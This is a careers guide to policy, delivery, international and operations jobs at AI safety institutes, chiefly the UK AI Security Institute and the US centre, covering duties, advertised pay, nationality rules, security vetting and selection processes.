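# Policy, international and operations jobs at AI safety institutes for people without a machine-learning background

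## What AI safety institutes are and which of their jobs need no machine-learning background

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and advises ministers, officials and other governments on the risks. The British government launched the first in 2023, and nine countries and the European Union now belong to a network of such bodies. Besides researchers, the institutes employ people who write policy advice, deal with foreign counterparts, manage contracts and research programmes, and run daily operations. Some of these jobs require no background in machine learning, the technique used to build nearly all current AI by training computer systems on data. Identifying them is difficult because "non-technical" can mean several different things in a job advert.

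### The UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best starting point because it publishes more about its hiring than its counterparts do. The government launched it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and it grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI says on its *Careers* page that it exists because acting responsibly on AI requires technical expertise inside government.

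The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself on its home page as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. This makes it a division of a British ministry, not a separate agency, so civil service recruitment rules govern its posts.

Much of the institute's work consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes one team's work in its summer 2026 advert for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. The team builds cyber ranges (simulated networks for a model to attack) and "capture the flag" hacking puzzles. It tests frontier models, the most capable ones available, including some that their developers haven't yet released. In one result on its home page, AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download,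 performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured that gap at six to ten months.

Besides hacking, the AI Security Institute lists chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems in its description of its research. It works on reducing these dangers as well as measuring them. It shares its findings with AI companies, British officials up to the Prime Minister's office, and allied governments. A minister who learns that the gap is now four to seven months still needs someone to explain what that means for protecting hospitals' computer systems, for example. Researchers can do some of this explaining, but it takes time away from testing.

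AISI is a research body, not a regulator. The mission on its home page covers monitoring AI development, evaluating risks, working with developers and informing policymakers. It includes no power to license a model, demand access to one or stop a release. Early access to models seems to depend on agreement with the companies. AISI has, for example, a memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind. AISI therefore has to persuade people, which is probably part of why it hires staff who can brief and negotiate.

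### The US centre and its three names

The American counterpart has changed its name twice in sixteen months but has stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In slides for an advisory committee that month, NIST (2025) confirmed that the centre would stay within NIST and serve as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI systems.

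The second change followed an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September. The order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), instructs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". By the next day NIST had updated its careers page to call the centre CAISSI, short for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

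The order changes very little besides vocabulary. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, explained that it defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI, and that it exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. It also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. Agencies have followed the order unevenly, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the websites of several departments in early December. In American job adverts, an "SI research engineer" is an AI research engineer. AI companies use "superintelligence", written as one word, to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field.

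CAISSI's legal status resembles AISI's. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, the centre is a research unit that reports directly to the NIST Director, and AI companies submit their models to it "on a voluntary basis" for testing before release. The executive branch assigns its duties, including seventeen tasks under the president's AI Action Plan.

A June 2026 draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would put a centre of this kind into statute. It would require the Secretary of Commerce to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST, which would add a fourth name. Control of the existing centre is also shifting somewhat. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. The centre was still working as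 part of NIST in late November, when it asked for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

### The other institutes and their network

The table lists the remaining members of the international network. Host bodies are those that governments named when they set up the institutes, and statuses are as of mid-2026 unless another date is given.

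| Country or bloc | Institute | Host body | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Network member; the government announced the institute in November 2025 |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Active; published on what evaluators should disclose |
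| European Union | EU AI Office | European Commission | Network member; also a regulator |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | No separate legal body; the defence and security secretariat and the enterprise directorate steer it | Active; published on evaluation with limited resources |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Network member |
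| Kenya | No dedicated institute when it joined in 2024 | None | Network member |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Active; published on testing whole AI systems |
| South Korea | Korean AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Network member; Seoul was the site of the 2026 meeting |

Unlike AISI and CAISSI, the EU AI Office helps enforce a law. Its policy staff work on the obligations that the EU's AI Act places on companies, including the rules for developers of general-purpose models.

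The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. For that meeting, NIST announced a joint mission statement, the results of a first joint testing exercise and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. The new name came from a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The United Kingdom then became the network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

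The purpose has narrowed along with the name. In the *Mission statement* of the original International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the members aimed to align their research, testing and guidance on AI safety, and to spread a common understanding of the subject to countries at every stage of development. They now describe their shared work as the science of measuring and evaluating AI. The British and American institutes and the network all dropped "safety" from their names within a single year, although the Canadian and Singaporean institutes have kept it.

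The network mostly produces agreed text. Its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), is about automated evaluation of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It is written for outside evaluators and covers choosing the right tests, keeping results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability and keeping proper logs. The subject is technical, but getting ten governments to agree on the wording takes diplomacy, which is one reason an institute needs staff for international work.

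### What counts as a non-ML role

AISI sorts its vacancies into technical and non-technical roles. The category mainly determines how the institute selects people, which nationalities it can hire, and whether the salary includes a "technical talent allowance". It is a poor guide to whether a job needs a machine-learning background. AISI's Workplace Technology Engineer, for example, has a technical job, but it supports the institute's internal operations and has little to do with AI research.

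A more useful category is the non-ML role, a job that doesn't require building, training or testing AI models but may require understanding the results. Even then, people who say they have "no technical background" can mean three different things.

People who say they have no machine-learning background may mean one of three things. Some lack machine-learning research skill, so they couldn't design a training run or write the code for an evaluation. Many of them still know a fair amount about AI, such as a product manager at a software company or an analyst who works on biosecurity. Others have no technical knowledge at all, and would struggle to follow a researcher explaining why a test result is uncertain. Others may be worried about having no relevant experience, technical or not. A new philosophy graduate and a consultant with five years of government contracts may know equally little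 about neural networks, but an employer will treat them differently. A non-ML role doesn't require machine-learning research skill, but it may still require technical knowledge or relevant experience, and three AISI adverts from 2026 differ in what they require.

The strategy and delivery adviser at the AI Security Institute (AISI) clearly fits the definition. The adviser is a generalist who works alongside a research team and handles its planning, contracts, briefings and contact with the rest of government. AISI's *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* advert is for a post with the Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, and AISI tells applicants that "you will not be doing research directly". It does want "technical curiosity", which it describes as asking engineers and researchers good questions and learning enough context to make sound decisions. It also discourages people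 who need to understand a subject from first principles before they act.

Someone can start the job knowing little about AI, but someone who finds the subject dull would not enjoy it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says that it is "not looking for a particular CV", but adds in the next sentence that the right person probably has a couple of years in consulting, a start-up or similar. The version of the advert on AISI's own job board, *Delivery Advisor, Red Team*, includes both statements.

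The technical programme manager, who plans and coordinates large projects across several of the institute's teams, is a borderline case. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, AISI* advert lists "strong technical fluency" as essential but experience with machine learning as only desirable. This suggests that a programme manager from aerospace or medical software could qualify.

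Further down, however, AISI justifies the job's special pay arrangements by saying it needs "in depth technical expertise in frontier AI safety", which is hard to reconcile with the list of criteria. The list is probably the better guide, because AISI says it covers everything it will select on, and the sentence about pay looks like standard text, recurring word for word in its other programme manager adverts. The job is therefore a non-ML role for people who are already comfortable working with engineers. It doesn't suit people with no technical knowledge, and the essential criteria also include a record of senior leadership.

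The chemical and biological post has the same job title but is closer to the research. The holder works inside a single research team, helps decide what it studies, and recommends which new technical work to start and which work to stop. In its *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio* advert, the AI Security Institute says applicants need not be machine-learning researchers. But it asks for enough fluency in frontier AI to be in constant conversation with people who are, and to know what a good experiment or evaluation looks like.

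In this post, even contact with other departments is technical. The holder manages the "technical interface" with bodies such as the Ministry of Defence and the UK Health Security Agency, on matters like data sharing and joint research, while other colleagues communicate the results. The holder of the sister post in AISI's cyber team will speak with government partners "on a technical level". Neither job requires building or testing a model, so both strictly meet the definition. In practice, both require someone who can already criticise the design of an evaluation. A biosecurity specialist who has followed AI closely might manage the first job.

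These jobs differ in the kind of judgement they require. A delivery adviser must judge whether a contract is worth its price and whether a minister will understand a briefing. The chem-bio programme manager must judge whether an experiment is worth running, which is hard without knowing a good deal about how such experiments go wrong. Applicants can usually learn more from the kind of decisions a job involves than from the word "technical" in its title.

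In the United States, CAISI does not divide its jobs the way AISI does. On its careers page, it describes its staff as engineers, scientists, security experts and measurement specialists, but says the list is not complete. Five of its six teams mainly measure AI systems or test their security. The sixth, Partnerships, manages agreements with AI companies and universities, writes guidelines and works with international standards bodies, so it is the team most likely to have jobs that need no machine-learning background.

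## What policy, international, delivery and operations staff do

Non-ML roles at AI safety institutes involve four main kinds of work. Delivery staff organise research projects, mostly for the researchers they work alongside. Policy and strategy staff write advice for ministers and for the institute's own leaders. International staff work with other governments and produce texts that several countries can accept. Operations staff hire people, pay bills and keep the offices and computer systems running.

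These jobs make up a large part of the UK's AI Security Institute. Its *Director AISI* advert of June 2026 gives a staff of about 200, including over 100 technical staff, while an advert from the spring gives a total of around 250. Either way, probably about a hundred people work in policy, delivery, operations and similar jobs.

Almost all the evidence about what these staff do comes from job adverts, which describe the duties an employer intends and are written to attract applicants, so a real working week may look quite different. People in these jobs seem to have published little or nothing about their daily work. The closest first-hand accounts come from a researcher. In *Reflections on AISI*, the researcher describes technical work informing policy choices, and in another post, on the AI Security Institute's website, praises conversations with diplomatic, policy and legal colleagues.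 Both posts give a colleague's impressions and reveal little about how a delivery or policy adviser spends the day.

### Delivery

The AI Security Institute (AISI) usually calls its delivery staff "strategy and delivery advisers". Its *Strategy and Delivery Adviser* advert for the Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team describes this as a profession unique to AISI that combines strategy, policy and project management. Advisers produce whatever the team needs to finish its research and get the results to people who can use them, such as a signed contract or a set of slides.

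The AI Security Institute's Red Team has a budget of about £1.5 million for outside work, and the institute expects the adviser to run the whole buying process. The adviser and a sub-team lead first decide what to buy, weighing its quality against its price and the researchers' time it would take up, including time spent correcting the supplier's work. The adviser then finds suppliers, takes the purchase through government procurement, negotiates and manages the contract, and makes sure the results reach the people who need them.

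On the cyber team, contractors help build the evaluations. The adviser tracks each project from the first design until the evaluation is ready for use, and deals with the commercial, finance and legal teams. The adviser doesn't have to write the evaluation, but needs to understand it well enough to notice if it is late or no longer fits its purpose.

The Societal Impacts team studies how AI systems influence what people believe, decide and do, partly through randomised trials with human participants. Its adviser therefore coordinates ethical and legal approvals, and arranges the grants or contracts that let outside researchers take part. The AI Security Institute also wants this adviser to help decide what the team should study. The Red Team's adviser has nearly the same title but considerably less say at first, and the institute discourages applicants who want to set strategy "from day one".

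Delivery advisers also handle requests from outside their team, which civil servants call commissions. The Red Team receives them from other parts of AISI, other departments, national security bodies and foreign partners. Its adviser decides which ones deserve the team's time, works out what each one requires, writes the briefing and presents it to people without a technical background. One project in the advert is a presentation at 10 Downing Street. The adviser would plan the content with researchers, build the slides and arrange the visit.

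The same adviser also has much more mundane tasks, such as scheduling reviews of research papers, getting clearance to publish them, maintaining the project-tracking software and organising team socials. On the Core Technology Team, which builds the software and computing systems that AISI's researchers use, the adviser analyses how much computing people use and what it costs. The AI Security Institute's *Strategy and Delivery Advisor* advert also lists automating routine reports.

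The most outward-facing delivery job is on the Testing team, which runs evaluations with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often before they release a model. In the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *AI Model Evaluations* advert, the strategy and delivery lead manages a whole testing exercise, coordinating the company and AISI's research teams to a tight deadline and then getting ministers and senior officials across government to agree the report.

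The AI Security Institute's Alignment Team pays outside researchers to do much of its research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. According to the institute's *Strategy & Operations Manager* advert, the team's manager for strategy and operations would take on two or three large projects in the first year. These could include raising more than £100 million from government, venture capitalists and philanthropists, managing a portfolio of more than 100 research projects, or repeating a 100-person academic conference at a larger size.

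The team's grant programme, the Alignment Project, had awarded a little over £27 million by June 2026, so the new manager would have to raise nearly four times as much to meet the fundraising target. Ambitious targets like this reflect what AISI hopes for rather than what a typical manager achieves.

### Policy and strategy

Unlike a delivery adviser, who works mainly for a research team, a strategy lead works mainly for ministers. The AI Security Institute's March 2026 *Strategy Lead* advert makes this person responsible for all advice to ministers on AI security questions that span several subjects. The lead also prepares ministers for Parliament, where they may be asked about a test result they learned of that morning.

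The strategy lead also works to remove legal and policy obstacles to AISI's own research. AISI's recent examples include reforms to the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's main law against hacking, and to the rules on testing for explicit material. Researchers who test whether a model can hack or produce illegal images probably risk breaking the law. The lead has to understand what the researchers need, find out what the law allows and work with the officials who could change it.

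The strategy team had nine people in March, and AISI asks it to secure the political support the institute needs. This is in slight tension with advising ministers on how serious AI risks are, since alarming findings could also strengthen the case for AISI's budget. But AISI says the team also provides "friendly scrutiny" of whether the institute is having an impact.

The strategy associate is a more junior post, and its main audience is AISI's executive committee, the small group that runs the institute. The AI Security Institute's *Strategy Associate* advert describes projects that start with a vague or disputed question. For example, the question might be whether AISI should start testing for a new kind of risk. The associate breaks the question into parts that evidence can answer, gathers that evidence, makes a recommendation and follows the matter through to a decision. The associate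 writes papers for the committee and drafts submissions, the formal papers used to request a decision from a minister.

A third policy job is to persuade the rest of government to prepare for much more powerful AI. According to the AI Security Institute's advert for a *Transformative AI Engagement Officer*, the officer finds out how such AI would affect each department, from health to defence. The officer also turns AISI's research into briefings, slides and demonstrations, and prepares the institute's leaders for meetings with ministers. The role counts as non-ML only because the officer doesn't build or test AI systems, and AISI still wants a deep understanding of how they are built.

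In October 2024, when the US centre was still the US AI Safety Institute, NIST advertised a similar mixture of writing and coordination in a programme and policy analyst job supporting the institute's director. The duties in *Management and Program Analyst (AI) Job in Washington, DC* (2024) included briefing papers, talking points, speeches, event planning and progress reports. The centre's priorities have since changed, so the advert is weaker evidence of what it needs now.

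### International work

The AI International Team at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), rather than AISI itself, does much of the UK's international work on AI safety. The team's *International AI Senior Policy Advisor* role, advertised in May 2026, covers all of the department's AI priorities, including AISI. The adviser manages relations with the United States and Canada, supports ministers' dealings with both countries and represents the UK in the technology meetings of the G7, a group of large advanced economies.

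The G7 work includes negotiating draft statements line by line until every country can accept the wording. A British negotiator needs to know beforehand which phrases would commit the UK to something it doesn't want, and that requires regular contact with the teams that write domestic policy. DSIT therefore includes regulation in this adviser's portfolio, and the adviser also brings foreign governments' views back into British decisions.

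It can be unclear whether a job belongs to AISI or to its department, DSIT. The OECD's contributor profile *Oliver Jones* includes "AI Security Institute" in his job title as deputy director for international AI policy, but its text places the post in DSIT. DSIT's vacancies are therefore also worth checking for people who want to do AISI's international work. However, AISI told applicants for the strategy associate post in August that a government reorganisation would move DSIT's jobs into new departments.

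AISI has some international staff of its own. The OECD's *Dylan Rogers* profile describes a senior policy adviser at AISI who leads international engagement on AI security protocols or standards and earlier worked on the AI summits in Britain and South Korea. In late 2024, AISI advertised for a *Senior Policy Adviser, International AI Safety Report* to work on a scientific report for governments around the world. The director oversees AISI's international strategy and represents the UK abroad.

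Staff work with partner institutes through the international network that the UK coordinates. After the San Diego meeting, the AI Security Institute said it would lead work to set out the members' shared lessons in more detail. The first guidance document followed around the time of the Seoul meeting, which companies and civil society groups also attended. The institute reports that members will next try to agree on best practices, particularly for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

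The network's members cooperate but also have national interests. In February 2026, NIST said its centre would keep advocating for US interests in the network while promoting rigorous measurement. A British official who coordinates the drafting has to find wording that suits both the US and countries with far fewer technical staff.

At the US centre, the nearest current job involves negotiating with companies more than with governments. In February 2026, NIST advertised for a social scientist to manage partnerships with the companies that build the most advanced models. According to NIST's *Industry Partnerships Manager* (2026), the manager negotiates agreements, oversees the drafting of legal documents and runs working groups of technical experts from several organisations. The manager also takes technical guidelines through public comment and revision, and supervises contact with standards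 bodies. NIST wants the manager to build consensus among experts at the frontier of the technology, who often disagree.

### Operations

AISI's operations staff handle its recruitment, human resources, finance, offices, security and internal software. The fullest description of their work is AISI's spring 2026 advert for a *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*. This person leads the group and deals with both the Treasury and research engineers who expect things to happen at the speed of a technology company.

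The AI Security Institute (AISI) recruits unusually actively for a government body. Its recruiters approach researchers and engineers at AI companies, who wouldn't normally consider the civil service, and attend conferences to meet them. Human resources staff take over once someone accepts. The job in the *People Adviser* advert, from December 2025, involves keeping accurate records, using HR systems and helping to run a single contact point for staff. The more senior job in the *People Operations Lead* advert covers contracts, visas, leave, departures and loans of staff from other departments.

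The AI Security Institute's *Operations Associate* advert describes a job mainly in finance and grants. The associate processes payment claims from organisations the institute funds and improves the systems used to handle them, for example by automating the monthly spending report for senior leaders. Applications closed on 26 May 2026, according to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*.

Operations staff who manage grants can influence which research gets funded. The AI Security Institute's March 2026 advert for a *Grants Manager* describes a role covering schemes that enabled more than £34 million of funding in 2025. The manager designs application and assessment processes, chairs decision boards and recommends what AISI should fund next. One of the schemes is the Alignment Project, which the Alignment Team's manager also helps to run, so delivery and operations work overlap.

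Other staff look after the workplace. The *Head of Business Operations* at the AI Security Institute (AISI) plans office space, improves internal systems and helps staff adapt to new ways of working, according to the job advert. The operations group also obtains buildings, computing power and approval for new software, and delays in this work can hold up research. Security work includes protecting AISI's information and systems. Some of this work is specialist engineering, so people without technical skills are more likely to work alongside the security team than in it.

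### Advertised pay

The table gives salaries as advertised, before any pension contribution. Dates are when the advert was open or closed to applications.

| Job | Kind of work | Employer | Date | Advertised pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber and Autonomous Systems adviser | Delivery | AI Security Institute | January 2026 | £40,415–£48,620 |
| Testing strategy and delivery lead | Delivery | AI Security Institute | January 2026 | £44,195–£48,620 |
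| Core Technology adviser | Delivery | AI Security Institute | May 2026 | £40,415–£48,620 |
| Societal Impacts adviser | Delivery | AI Security Institute | July 2026 | £44,620–£52,090 |
| Red Team adviser | Delivery | AI Security Institute | August 2026 | £44,620–£52,090 |
| Alignment strategy and operations manager | Delivery | AI Security Institute | January 2026 | £54,415–£64,995 |
| Transformative AI engagement officer | Policy | AI Security Institute | February 2026 | £40,415–£48,620 |
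| Strategy associate | Policy | AI Security Institute | August 2026 | £47,355–£52,090 |
| Strategy lead | Policy | AI Security Institute | March 2026 | £54,415–£64,995 |
| Programme and policy analyst | Policy | NIST | November 2024 | $99,200–$153,354 |
| International senior policy adviser | International | DSIT | May 2026 | £54,415–£64,995 |
| Industry partnerships manager | Partnerships | NIST | February 2026 | $169,279–$197,200 |
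| People adviser | Operations | AI Security Institute | December 2025 | From £33,015 |
| Operations associate | Operations | AI Security Institute | May 2026 | £36,735–£43,020 |
| Grants manager | Operations | AI Security Institute | March 2026 | £54,415–£64,995 |
| Head of business operations | Operations | AI Security Institute | March 2026 | £67,250–£79,440 |
| Deputy director, talent and operations | Operations | AI Safety Institute | April 2026 | £81,000–£117,800 |
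| Director | Leadership | AI Security Institute | June 2026 | £100,000–£162,500 |

British pay depends more on civil service grade than on the kind of work. The strategy lead, grants manager, Alignment Team manager and international adviser all have the same salary range. In most of these posts, people new to the civil service start at the bottom of the range. Some ranges cover more than one location, with lower pay outside London. The January testing lead and August strategy associate posts appear to share a grade, but the August range is about 7% higher, probably because of a pay rise.

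### From a test result to a minister and a partner government

This example is hypothetical and based on the job adverts. Suppose a company gives AISI early access to a model, and in a simulated hospital network the model breaks through defences that stopped every earlier model.

1. **Preparing the test.** The Testing team's strategy and delivery lead agrees a timetable with the company. Months earlier, the cyber team's adviser managed the contractors who helped to build the simulated network.

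2. **Checking the result.** Researchers repeat the test and look for mistakes, such as a flaw in the simulation that made the attack too easy. Only they can judge whether the finding is sound. The cyber team's adviser asks them how sure they are and what would change their minds, because a minister will want to know.

3. **Agreeing the report.** The testing lead assembles the findings, coordinates with the company and gets the report agreed by senior officials and ministers. If release is days away, AISI's director probably hears by phone long before anyone finishes a report.

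4. **Deciding who can see the details.** A full description of the attack could help criminals copy it. AISI has had a policy adviser for this area, as the Centre for Science and Policy's *Tiffany Perry* profile shows, with the title "National Security and Disclosure". The title suggests that this person would help to decide what to share with the security agencies, other departments and the public.

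5. **Advising the minister.** The strategy lead writes a short paper on what the model can do, how certain the researchers are and what the government could do about it. The options might include warning hospitals or asking the company to strengthen its safeguards, since AISI can't block the release itself. The engagement officer may prepare slides or a demonstration, and the director and chief research officer answer the minister's questions.

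6. **Telling a partner government.** If ministers want to inform the United States, the director settles the approach and DSIT's adviser for the Americas arranges the contact. Researchers at AISI would probably explain the technical details directly to researchers at the US centre. The American partnerships manager might then raise the finding with the company, although NIST's advert doesn't set out a procedure for this.

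The adverts don't specify who decides whether a finding is serious enough to go to a minister, or whether the company must consent before AISI shares it abroad. The answers may depend on agreements with the company and on how urgent the danger seems.

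## Who can be hired, how selection works and whether these are entry-level jobs

AISI has stricter nationality rules for policy, delivery and operations jobs than for research jobs. Most of these non-research jobs require some professional experience, but a few are realistic first jobs. The US centre hires only American citizens. In early December 2026, neither institute's careers page listed a policy, delivery or international vacancy.

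### Nationality and the right to work

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, but non-technical staff must meet the civil service nationality rules. AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, lists the main ways to qualify as Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain (permanent residence) and EU settled status.

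The adverts set narrower eligibility rules than this summary. For example, DSIT's advert for an international senior policy adviser accepts Commonwealth citizens only if they already have the right to work in the UK, and says DSIT can't sponsor visas for the post. A Canadian in Toronto has an eligible passport but would need to get a visa another way.

The adverts also mention indefinite leave to remain, but only for people who could have applied to the EU settlement scheme by the end of 2020. An American settled in Britain therefore seems eligible according to the careers page but not according to the adverts, and should ask the recruitment team before applying.

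The AI Security Institute's Red Team advert lists the standard eligible groups, but further down it encourages people of any nationality to apply. The invitation to all nationalities is probably left over from a template for technical jobs. The institute also published its Societal Impacts advert with the same invitation, and with drafting notes still in the text. Applicants are safer assuming that the stricter list applies.

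The "technical talent allowance" in adverts for technical jobs is ordinary pay on top of a base salary. Applicants for policy and delivery jobs can usually expect only the base salary.

### Security vetting

Everyone who joins the AI Security Institute (AISI) has to pass the government's baseline checks, and some jobs also require national security vetting. The official guidance, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, lists five levels: the Accreditation Check, the Counter Terrorist Check (CTC), Level 1B, the Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV). According to AISI, a CTC or SC usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and DV usually requires at least ten.

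These periods can exclude people who meet the nationality rule, including British citizens who have just returned from several years abroad. The operations associate needs only the baseline checks, while the strategy lead needs an SC. For the Red Team adviser, AISI requires the baseline checks but strongly prefers people who could also pass a CTC. In August AISI warned applicants for the strategy associate post that vetting levels were changing, so the level in an advert may have changed by the time someone starts.

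### How AISI selects people

Non-technical applicants send a CV and go through two to four interviews, including a conversation with AISI's leadership. Some posts also involve a presentation or a take-home task. Most of the 2026 adverts list a short interview about experience and motivation, then a longer one that includes a task, and then a final meeting with senior staff. For many of these posts, applicants also write a personal statement of 250 to 750 words.

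If many people apply, AISI may reject candidates for most posts on their CV alone, but for the international adviser post DSIT says it will use only the personal statement to narrow the field.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tells non-technical applicants on its careers page that they don't have to use STAR, a format in which a candidate describes a situation, a task, an action and a result. But in its advert for a strategy lead, it asks candidates to prepare STAR examples. Most of the adverts also include an assessment of civil service "behaviours", such as "Delivering at Pace". Preparing a few STAR examples is probably worthwhile for any of the jobs.

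The rules on using AI also vary by post. Strategy lead candidates write a ministerial briefing of up to two pages before their second interview, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) encourages them to use AI for it. They then have to explain which model they used, what their prompts were and what judgements they made. AISI asks applicants for the Core Technology adviser post to write their 250-word statement without AI.

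For many of its posts, AISI keeps good unsuccessful candidates on a reserve list for 12 months and may offer those who narrowly miss out a similar job at a lower grade.

Existing civil servants can also take some posts on loan from their own department. Staff of certain other public bodies can come on secondment, which means working at the AI Security Institute temporarily while keeping their original job. The institute offered both arrangements for its operations associate and strategy lead posts. Applicants need their current employer's agreement before they apply.

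### Hiring in the United States and Australia

CAISI requires US citizenship and, in most cases, in-person work in Washington or San Francisco. Its careers page, which NIST last updated on 30 September 2026, lists all six teams as not hiring, including Partnerships, the team most likely to need non-ML staff. It still listed them that way in early December.

The centre seems unlikely to expand soon. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and has lost staff. It also has no permanent director. The government fired one director within days of hiring them in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

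The February advert for a partnerships manager shows what the centre may want when it hires again. NIST used direct-hire authority, a faster process for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates, and read only the first two pages of each résumé. Applicants could meet the basic requirement with a social science degree or equivalent knowledge from experience, and relevant volunteer work counted. But they also needed a year of experience at a level equivalent to GS-14, the second-highest grade on the main federal pay scale. That year had to include negotiating formal partnerships and managing major programmes or policy issues.

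A job that accepts social scientists may still require AI experience. NIST accepted a social science background for an AI standards coordinator job elsewhere in the agency, but also asked for experience in technical research or development involving AI tools. According to the advert, the agency doesn't rank applicants or give preference to military veterans under direct hire.

People can work with the centre in some ways without becoming federal employees. In a December 2025 call for expressions of interest, the centre, then called CAISI, mentioned guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits. It mainly wanted engineers, scientists and security experts, but also invited others with "a passion for AI" to register.

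Australia's institute had a clearer opening for policy staff when it recruited its founding team. *Join the founding team* (2025), a guide by Good Ancestors, a nonprofit with no formal link to the institute, describes jobs for "AI Risk Specialists" who explain research to policymakers and contribute to international work. The more junior role required interest or experience in AI safety, security or governance, as well as an understanding of large language models and technical AI governance (technical methods for overseeing AI).

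Only Australian citizens could apply, but they could work from anywhere in the country. Applications for most of the jobs closed on 18 January 2026. Suitable candidates who didn't get a job could stay in a pool for up to 18 months, and other Australian government agencies could also recruit from it.

### What AISI has open

AISI's careers page lists only one vacancy, for a Workplace Technology Engineer. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI's testing, research and work on technical standards. Some of this money will probably pay for new staff, but it is unclear how many would work in policy or delivery.

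### Whether these jobs are an entry path

The table compares what eight British adverts from 2026 required. "Baseline" means that the job needs no national security vetting.

| Job | Employer | Experience | Knowledge of AI | Vetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations associate | AI Security Institute | Evidence of organisational skill from work, study or personal projects | None listed | Baseline |
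| Core Technology adviser | AI Security Institute | No minimum; some of a list of skills and attitudes | Interest in AI and willingness to engage with technical detail | Baseline |
| Societal Impacts adviser | AI Security Institute | Open to a range of experience levels | Ability to follow academic research | Baseline; CTC eligibility preferred |
| Red Team adviser | AI Security Institute | Has run projects and managed contracts or suppliers | Technical curiosity | Baseline; CTC eligibility preferred |
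| Transformative AI engagement officer | AI Security Institute | Able to run projects; government experience only desirable | Deep understanding | SC |
| Strategy associate | AI Security Institute | Strategy consultancy or a central strategy team | Desirable only | CTC |
| International senior policy adviser | DSIT | International and cross-government work; line management skills | None listed | SC |
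| Strategy lead | AI Security Institute | Advice to ministers or senior officials; deep knowledge of central government | Ability to grasp technical material quickly | SC |

"Entry path" could mean a first job after university, a first AI job for an experienced professional, or a step towards later work in AI policy. These jobs best suit experienced professionals moving into AI.

The operations associate post is the most realistic first job for a new graduate. The AI Security Institute accepted evidence from academic and personal projects, and treated earlier work in a start-up, government or research as a bonus. It still wanted a concrete example of operational work in the personal statement. Running the budget for a student conference, for instance, would probably have counted.

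The Core Technology and Societal Impacts posts are also possible first jobs. For Societal Impacts, the AI Security Institute's only essential requirement was wanting to reduce the risks of frontier AI. But people who only just meet that minimum may not be hired. A graduate may be competing with people who have spent three years managing projects, and the adverts don't show who was chosen.

A nonprofit may be a better place to start, especially for people who need a visa. In its *Hiring Associate* advert, GovAI, which researches AI governance, suggests the job for people one to three years into a first job in operations, administration or similar work. It counts internships and student societies as relevant experience, and can sponsor visas in Britain and the United States.

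One of these posts could be an experienced professional's first job in AI. Someone with four years in strategy consulting could meet the strategy associate's main requirement without having worked on AI, and a diplomat could likewise meet the main requirement for the international post. The AI Security Institute says its strategy team already includes people from the civil service, technology companies and consulting.

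But the experience has to suit the post. AISI wanted a "seasoned Whitehall operator" as its strategy lead, meaning someone who knows how British central government works, so a consultant who had never advised a minister or senior official would struggle to get the job. For its engagement officer, AISI required deep knowledge of AI but not experience in government. Someone who had spent two years studying AI policy at a think tank might be a better candidate for that post than a senior official new to the subject.

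**Operations jobs may lead to later AI policy work.** AISI tells applicants that operations associates will have chances to move into broader operations, programme delivery or jobs that span several teams. The Effective Altruism opportunities board lists the post as a way to build career capital, meaning skills, contacts and credentials that help with later jobs. These are predictions by an employer and a job board, so they are weak evidence about where people end up.

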